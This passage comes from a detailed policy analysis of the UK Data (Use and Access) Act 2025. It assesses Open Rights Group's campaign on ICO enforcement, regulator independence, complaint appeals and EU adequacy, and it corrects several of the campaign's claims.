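Delli Santi's case for changing the regulator, the ICO, began with how rarely it used its strongest powers. In 2021–22 the ICO received more than 40,000 complaints but issued only four fines under the UK GDPR, worth £633,000 in total, and no enforcement notices, which are binding orders to change a practice. ORG's study of 2023–24, which delli Santi co-wrote, counted one fine and two enforcement notices against public bodies, and eight enforcement actions against private organisations. In February 2025 David Erdos, a Cambridge legal scholar, noted that the ICO had not fined any company or issued one with an enforcement notice under the UK GDPR for a full year.

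Clement-Jones proposed deleting clause 90's list of matters for the regulator to consider, which included innovation, competition, crime prevention and national security. Delli Santi argued that the list treated data protection as an obstacle to growth and security, when both depend on public trust. He quoted the government's guidance on growth, which warns that businesses that break the rules harm those that follow them.

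Delli Santi exaggerated when he wrote that clause 90 would require "a more condoning and lenient approach", because the regulator only has to consider the listed matters, and its principal objective is still to protect personal data. He also said that the amendment would give the ICO a clear duty to investigate infringements, but Clement-Jones's explanatory statement, which delli Santi reproduced in December, mentions only the deletions. The Act kept the list of matters the regulator must consider.

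Another amendment would have allowed the ICO to give an organisation only one reprimand, a published criticism with no legal force, in a fixed period. The ICO had issued 28 reprimands to public bodies in 2023–24, some for serious failures. Two police forces had recorded hundreds of thousands of people's conversations without consent, and disclosures by public bodies had put victims of abuse at risk, in one case forcing a person to move house.

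Delli Santi's best example was the Home Office. It received three reprimands in 2022, one for answering more than 22,000 subject access requests late, and by his account another in 2024. He did not mention that the ICO also issued the department an enforcement notice in 2024 over its GPS tagging of migrants. In 2022 the ICO had chosen to fine public bodies less often, arguing that fines take money from the services people use. That argument does not apply to enforcement notices, which cost the public little. The cap, which did not become law, might have pushed the ICO towards notices, but nothing in delli Santi's account of the amendment would have stopped the ICO from giving informal advice instead.

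### Who appoints the regulator

Under Schedule 14, ministers appoint the non-executive members of the new Information Commission. Clement-Jones's amendments would have transferred these appointments, and responsibility for the budget, to a select committee of MPs. They would also have removed clauses 91 and 92 on codes of practice, including the duty to consult the minister. Delli Santi noted that parliamentary committees in 2003, 2006 and 2014, and more recently Gordon Brown's commission for the Labour Party, had recommended a larger role for Parliament.

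Delli Santi argued that John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, had repeatedly sided with the government of the day. Edwards had supported the Conservative bill, which several other public watchdogs criticised, and then Labour's, even though it dropped measures he had backed. Delli Santi conceded that "correlation does not prove causation". His more serious evidence was correspondence released under freedom of information law, which he said showed Edwards regretting the loss of the DPDI Bill and telling staff to carry out as much of it as the ICO's discretion allowed. He also pointed to the government's removal of the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority in January 2025 as a sign of what ministers might do to other regulators.

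The ICO's *Information Commissioner's updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill* repeated Edwards's support for the Bill and stressed that his office was independent. His support was qualified, since the ICO had asked for the explanatory notes to say that recognised legitimate interests require a proportionality check. Ministers kept the power to make appointments. A select committee would have made them in public and outside ministers' direct control, though party politics would still have been involved because the governing party normally holds most of a committee's seats.

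### Appeals over dropped complaints

If the ICO drops a complaint, the complainant can ask the Information Tribunal to make the ICO deal with it properly, but the tribunal will not decide whether the ICO reached the right answer. Clement-Jones proposed letting the tribunal decide that too. Delli Santi had a direct interest in this change. ORG and others had complained to the ICO about Meta's plans to train AI on users' data, and the ICO dropped the complaints without what he considered a meaningful investigation.

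Lord Vallance, the science minister, rejected the change. He called the existing system "well-balanced and equitable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. Clement-Jones asked the government to look again at the confusion between courts and tribunals, and withdrew his amendment on 16 December.

According to delli Santi, the government had also argued that the tribunal lacked the experience and procedures for such cases. He replied that it already reviewed the substance of the ICO's decisions when companies appealed. The credit agency Experian had challenged an enforcement notice there, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI a notice and a fine. This is a good answer to the argument about competence, although Clearview won its first appeal because the tribunal thought its business fell outside the ICO's jurisdiction.

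Delli Santi was less convincing when he called it irrational to treat companies and complainants differently. A company appeals because the regulator has punished it or ordered it to do something, and the law commonly gives more protection to people in that position. Complainants can also sue the organisation they complained about, though few can afford to. But he understated the imbalance when he wrote that complainants could use judicial review to challenge the ICO "on merit". Judicial review tests whether a decision was lawful, so it does not normally give them a fresh decision on the substance.

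He cited a freedom of information response showing that the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of the 25,582 data protection complaints it received in 2024. He printed the share as 0.00%, though it is about 0.004%, and did not explain what "regulatory action" covered. The ICO closes many complaints informally, by giving its view on whether an organisation complied and advising it on what to put right. The phrase probably covers only formal steps such as reprimands, notices and fines, in which case the figure leaves out people who got help informally.

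It therefore doesn't support the claim in his briefing to MPs that the ICO "acted upon only one complaint", or his statement to the Commons committee that victims of serious violations had a better chance of winning the lottery than of getting meaningful redress. It does suggest that a complaint from the public almost never leads to formal enforcement, which matters most for the right of appeal.

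### The last months in Parliament

Open Rights Group's *DUA Bill Amendments HoC report stage*, a briefing without a named author, supported three proposals by MPs when the Bill returned to the full House of Commons in May 2025. The Green MP Siân Berry's new clause, NC15, addressed delli Santi's February request for better treatment of vulnerable complainants, such as victims of domestic abuse and stalking. It would have required a special complaints procedure for them and allowed appeals to the tribunal over dropped complaints. To support the clause, ORG repeated the 0.00% figure and the argument about Experian and Clearview.

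Labour's Alex Sobel proposed amendment 10, which would have barred data transfers to countries where people lack effective legal remedies. Ministers of both parties had said they did not intend to use their powers to lower protection, and ORG replied that they should therefore not object to writing the limit into law.

NC7, from the Liberal Democrat Steff Aquarone, would have given people a right to prove their identity without digital tools where this was reasonably practicable. It was aimed at employers, landlords and others who might stop accepting non-digital proof, although the Bill itself did not oblige anyone to use digital identity services. ORG cited a Lloyds Bank survey that estimated 1.6 million people were offline. It also cited the failures of the Home Office's digital visas, which had left some migrants struggling to prove their right to work or rent. None of the three proposals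 is in the Act.

By then copyright dominated the debate. The government was consulting on whether to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Kidron led a campaign in the Lords to make the companies reveal which works they had used, and peers wrote her proposals into the Bill in January. The Commons removed them, and in May and June the Lords repeatedly sent back new versions. Ministers said they did not want to legislate before they had finished considering the consultation. Peers gave way on 11 June, after the government agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months of the Bill becoming law.

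The dispute kept the Bill in the news but did not help ORG's other amendments. At that stage the two Houses consider only the points on which they still disagree, and they had already agreed on ministers' powers, police logging and the regulator.

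## The judgment on the Act and the dispute over EU adequacy

ORG criticised the new law in a June 2025 press release, *Dangerous Data Bill Affects Us All, Not Just Creative Industries*. James Baker, who manages ORG's Platform Power programme, called the law "a power grab from the public to the powerful". He meant that organisations could now do more with people's data and that ministers could, with little scrutiny, change the rules on sharing it. ORG overstated the change when it said that people no longer had a right to opt out of automated decisions, since the Act keeps restrictions on decisions that use special category data.

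Baker also warned that losing the EU's adequacy decision would be "disastrous" for a government trying to grow the economy. The week before, eight European civil society groups had written to Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for data protection. ORG coordinated the letter with Privacy International and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups to which ORG belongs, but Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk* does not list ORG as a signatory. The groups asked McGrath to reassess the UK's status and to extend it only if British protection matched the EU's. They feared that the UK would become a "data laundering hub", through which companies could pass Europeans' data to countries with weaker laws.

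Much of the letter's annex covered secret orders to weaken encryption, the intelligence agencies' bulk datasets and police use of facial recognition, which are unrelated to the DUA Act. The Commission judges a country's whole system, so its decision could not settle whether ORG was right about any particular clause.

### The September analysis

The Commission published a draft renewal of the UK's adequacy decision on 22 July 2025. For a country to be found adequate, its rules need not be identical to the EU's, but its protection must be "essentially equivalent" in practice as well as in law. The Commission found that the UK still met this standard. Delli Santi disagreed that September in *Analysis of the Draft UK Adequacy Decision* (2025), a paper he signed and his fullest judgment on the Act.

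None of its 12 chapters is about automated decisions, the first subject in his briefings to both Houses. He did not explain why, but the subject matters less to Europeans than to people in Britain. The Commission expects that a company in the EU that collects someone's data will usually make such decisions itself, under EU law.

The first two chapters cover changes that the Conservatives made in 2023. ORG and the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, had won court rulings against an exemption that let the Home Office restrict people's data rights for immigration control. The courts found that the exemption lacked safeguards required by Article 23 of the UK GDPR, and ministers rewrote it twice. Delli Santi argued that other exemptions in the Data Protection Act 2018 have the same defect, but that courts can no longer correct it. A 2023 law on retained EU legislation had ranked the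 2018 Act above the UK GDPR, and section 106 of the DUA Act kept that ranking.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) partly supported delli Santi in its *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025). It agreed that the listed exemptions take precedence over Article 23, though it called the implications uncertain. This may be his best argument for a future court challenge, but the problem comes mostly from the 2023 law.

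### Commercial uses of data

The Commission wrote that organisations could not rely on recognised legitimate interests or the new compatible purposes for commercial ends, because both lists serve clear public interests. Delli Santi replied that ministers could add commercial purposes. Any addition must safeguard an objective in Article 23, but one of those is "an important economic or financial interest of the United Kingdom". The minister also needs only to "consider" the use of data necessary, and delli Santi doubted that a court could find that a minister had failed to do so.

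If a minister added the training of AI models on customer records, arguing that the economy needed it, a court could still ask whether the minister had rationally concluded that this was necessary to safeguard a national interest, and whether the instrument respected human rights. Delli Santi therefore went too far in saying that ministers could approve "any" commercial interest. But the Commission was also wrong to rule out commercial uses altogether, since a company can profit from a use of data that serves an important national interest.

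The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives ministers more discretion over compatible purposes than over recognised legitimate interests. When they add a recognised legitimate interest, they must have regard to people's rights and the needs of children, but section 71, which covers compatible purposes, does not repeat this duty. Delli Santi did not mention the difference.

He also argued that companies could already use the lists commercially. He gave the example of a data broker that sells personal data to the police and relies on the entry for detecting or preventing crime. The broker would not have to weigh the sale against the interests of the people in its files. It would still have to show that the sale was necessary for that purpose, which would be harder for a whole database than for one suspect's records. Section 70 also extends the right to object to cover processing based on recognised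 legitimate interests. A person would have to know about the sale to object, but the broker would then have to justify continuing.

The EDPB identified an easier route for such a sale. When a public body says it needs data for a public task, the organisation holding the data may accept that statement without checking whether the need is real. The EDPB asked the Commission to monitor this closely and said police and intelligence agencies should not use such requests to get around the legal limits on their powers to demand data. It still welcomed the idea of a list of recognised interests, which it thought made the law clearer.

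### Sensitive data and scientific research

Delli Santi thought ministers could use section 74 to weaken the protection of special category data. They could designate political party membership as a new kind of sensitive data, then exempt it from the general prohibition on using such data. Parties' membership lists, which the law now protects as data on political opinions, would lose that protection.

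The wording of section 74 does not support this, and the Commission was right on the point. Ministers may lift only prohibitions that they have added themselves. The prohibition on processing data that reveals political opinions comes from Article 9 of the UK GDPR, so it would still apply if ministers added a second prohibition and then removed it. British courts also tend to read powers to amend legislation narrowly when the wording is unclear.

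Delli Santi's argument about research was better. Section 67 covers any research, including commercial research, that "can reasonably be described as scientific", and requires only public health studies to be in the public interest. Section 68 lets people consent to an area of research before the researchers can fully say how they will use the data. The Commission replied that both sections follow the recitals of the EU GDPR, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. Delli Santi accepted that the language was similar but pointed out that recitals carry less legal weight than articles.

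Delli Santi and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, both feared that AI companies would describe product development as science in order to reuse people's data. The risk is real because much commercial work on AI can plausibly be called research. The Act sets some limits. Technological development counts as scientific research only so far as it can reasonably be described as scientific, and a research purpose does not by itself allow an organisation to reuse data it collected with consent.

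Delli Santi's name for section 68, "purposeless consent", is unfair, because researchers must follow recognised ethical standards and, where their purposes allow, let people agree to only part of the research. He also repeated the claim that section 77 would excuse companies that scrape the web from telling people they do so, although Baroness Jones had already answered that claim in the Lords. The European Data Protection Board did not think that section 77 undermined the equivalence of UK and EU data protection.

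### Sending data on to other countries

The Commission also has to consider where European data might go after it reaches the UK. Under the old UK rules, which matched the EU's, ministers could approve transfers to a country only if its protection was essentially equivalent to the UK's. Schedule 7 of the DUA Act instead requires that protection there be "not materially lower" than in the UK, and gives ministers a shorter list of things to consider.

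Delli Santi found three omissions from the list. The list does not mention how police and intelligence agencies in the other country get access to data. The country must have an authority that enforces data protection, but the list does not require it to be independent. The list refers to "judicial or non-judicial redress", so a country might qualify without letting people go to court.

The EDPB noted the same changes. It insisted that protection for onward transfers must include an independent regulator and enforceable rights, and asked the European Commission to explain its assessment further. In the final text, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), the Commission reported an assurance from the British authorities that ministers would consider government access and case law, but the assurance does not cover the regulator's independence or access to a court.

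The list is not exhaustive, and a country with no independent regulator would probably fall materially below British standards anyway. But delli Santi had good reason to call the assurance "rather unconvincing", because a later government could abandon it without changing the law. ORG had supported an amendment by Alex Sobel meant to prevent this, but it failed.

Delli Santi was less persuasive on a clause that lets ministers consider the "desirability of facilitating transfers". He thought it would allow them to approve transfers for reasons unrelated to data protection. The Commission answered that ministers can consider this only if the destination country also passes the main test, and the Act supports that reading.

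He also criticised the rules for companies that send data to countries that ministers have not approved. A company must have safeguards such as a contract, and must conclude, "acting reasonably and proportionately", that the protection is good enough. Delli Santi feared that a transfer could be lawful because the company had behaved reasonably, even if people had no effective remedy abroad. The Commission replied that the standard of protection is the same as for approved countries. This does not fully answer him, because a company can make a reasonable mistake about foreign law.

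### The regulator

Delli Santi expected political pressure on the new Information Commission. Ministers would control its chair's pay and appoint the other non-executive members, whom they could dismiss without asking Parliament. He again cited the removal of the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, after which the ICO made five commitments to support growth, including a promise to relax enforcement of cookie consent rules. He took these commitments as proof that the threat of dismissal already worked.

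The order of events does not prove that one caused the other. Ministers could not remove John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, without an address from both Houses, and the new chair will have the same protection. Delli Santi was also wrong to say that the other members would have no significant protection. Ministers may dismiss them only on listed grounds, such as serious misconduct, a conflict of interest or unfitness for the job, and must make the decision public and give the member a statement of reasons. However, words like "unfit" leave room for argument, and a minister can also influence a board through appointments.

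He also objected to the regulator's new objective, which places promoting public confidence in the use of data alongside protecting it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a regulator's main task is to enforce the GDPR fully. The Commission replied that enforcement remained the regulator's main role and that EU law also balances data protection against other interests.

Delli Santi's evidence on enforcement was much stronger. The Commission had counted 12 fines, 12 enforcement notices and 120 reprimands since 2021, but this total does not show the recent decline. Delli Santi used figures that David Erdos had taken from the ICO's annual reports.

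| ICO activity | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR investigations | 285 | 43 |
| UK GDPR fines | 3, worth £13 million | 2, worth £3.8 million |
| Cases that ended in a reprimand | 31 | 9 |
| Complaints without a response in 90 days | 15% | 70% |
| Complaints still open | 9,168 | 15,810 |

The drop in the value of fines means little, because a single fine of £12.7 million against TikTok made up almost all of the earlier total. The delays and the drop in investigations are harder to excuse, since new complaints rose by only 6.5%. Delli Santi also criticised the ICO for taking no action over a leak that exposed the details of about 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK after the Taliban takeover.

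The decline began before the DUA Act became law, so the Act did not cause it. Delli Santi left out that the Act gives the regulator new powers to order reports and to summon people for interview. But these powers will achieve little if the regulator opens so few investigations.

### What ORG wanted from the Commission

Open Rights Group's *Draft UK Adequacy Decision*, a summary without a named author, recognised the importance of keeping adequacy and did not ask the EU to end it. It welcomed the expiry date in the draft decision and proposed talks with the British government, closer monitoring and a way to handle European data separately under stricter rules. ORG thought separate handling was already worth exploring for scientific research and law enforcement.

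In his final chapter, delli Santi explains the emphasis on monitoring. Ministers can change important rules by statutory instrument in 28 to 40 days, whereas the Commission's draft relied on periodic reviews. He doubts that the Commission would react in time.

In an opinion adopted on 16 October, the EDPB welcomed the "continuing alignment" between British and EU law but asked for more detail on many points, including the regulator's new structure and its use of sanctions. On 4 December, Lord Clement-Jones asked in the Lords how confident ministers were of getting a decision in time (Hansard, *Data Adequacy Status*, 2025). He thought the standard they were trying to meet was shifting, because the EU was preparing to change its own GDPR. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that the government was confident about the EU's review. If the EU loosens its rules, some of the differences that delli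 Santi criticised will shrink.

### The renewal and delli Santi's response

The Commission renewed the adequacy decision until 27 December 2031 on 19 December 2025, after the member states approved the renewal. It also covers data used for immigration control, which the 2021 decision had excluded. ORG criticised the decision, but its court victories helped to widen it, because the Commission accepted that the immigration exemption, rewritten after those cases, now had proper safeguards.

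The final text focuses especially on rules that ministers make under the Act, data transfers and the regulator's handling of complaints. If protection may no longer be adequate, the Commission should ask the UK to fix the problem within a set period, normally three months at most. If the UK does not, the Commission will begin the process of suspending, repealing or narrowing the decision. In an emergency, it can act immediately.

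In his EDRi article *UK adequacy decision*, Delli Santi called the result "a mixed bag". He welcomed the monitoring and the expiry date, but thought the Commission still underestimated ministers' powers and the threat to the regulator's independence. The monitoring was less new than he suggested, since the Commission already monitored British law under the 2021 decision. The explicit attention to ministers' new powers does address part of his complaint.

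Delli Santi misdescribed the EDPB's opinion when he wrote that it had found the Commission too relaxed about ministers' powers over lawful grounds, automated decisions and special category data. The opinion's examples were transfers, automated decisions and the governance of the regulator. The EDPB did not consider the list of recognised interests a problem in itself, and its press release *Draft UK adequacy decisions* described close alignment on special category data.

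He also said that leaving the European Convention on Human Rights would bring a "certain halt" to data transfers from the EU. Leaving would put adequacy at serious risk, because the Commission based its decision partly on the UK's membership. But companies could still send data under approved contracts, at greater cost.

### The risk that remains

In its June release, ORG said losing adequacy would cost British businesses £1 billion to £1.6 billion, but it named no source. The range matches an estimate published in November 2020 by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, and University College London. That estimate covered what companies would pay for contracts and legal advice if the UK never obtained an adequacy decision. The figure was more than four years old by June, and ORG did not adjust it for inflation or for the contracts companies had put in place since.

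The renewal removed the immediate danger that the Commission would refuse, but ORG and its allies had also warned that the EU's Court of Justice might annul a renewal, and that danger remains. The court struck down two earlier Commission decisions on transfers to the United States, Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield. EDRi's *UK data adequacy under scrutiny* cited both cases as a warning. A case could begin with a complaint to a national regulator in the EU, which could ask a national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The judges would not have to accept the Commission's view of British law or the assurances it received from ministers.

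### The Act in use

Most of the contested provisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, including those on research, recognised legitimate interests and compatible purposes. Ministers do not appear to have added any recognised legitimate interests. Bartley and Dhoot's guide to the Act, *The new recognised legitimate interests lawful basis*, lists only the original five: requests from public bodies, national security and defence, emergencies, crime and safeguarding.

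This fits Jones's prediction that ministers would use the power sparingly, but delli Santi's main fear concerns a future government. In his response to the renewal, he warned that a government led by Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, could use the powers to break suddenly with EU rules and legalise data seizures like those of DOGE in the United States.

The argument over complaints has moved from Parliament to the regulator. After the Commission published its draft, the ICO consulted on a triage system for complaints. Delli Santi described this as a proposal to let the Commissioner "ignore" complaints at will. The UK GDPR already lets the regulator decide how far to investigate, and some form of triage is hard to avoid with about 40,000 complaints a year. But formally allowing it to set more of them aside could turn the recent delays into policy, and people have little chance of overturning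 such decisions on appeal.

The Information Commission inherited this problem when it replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. Its first two months are too short to test delli Santi's prediction that ministers would use their control over appointments and pay to influence it.
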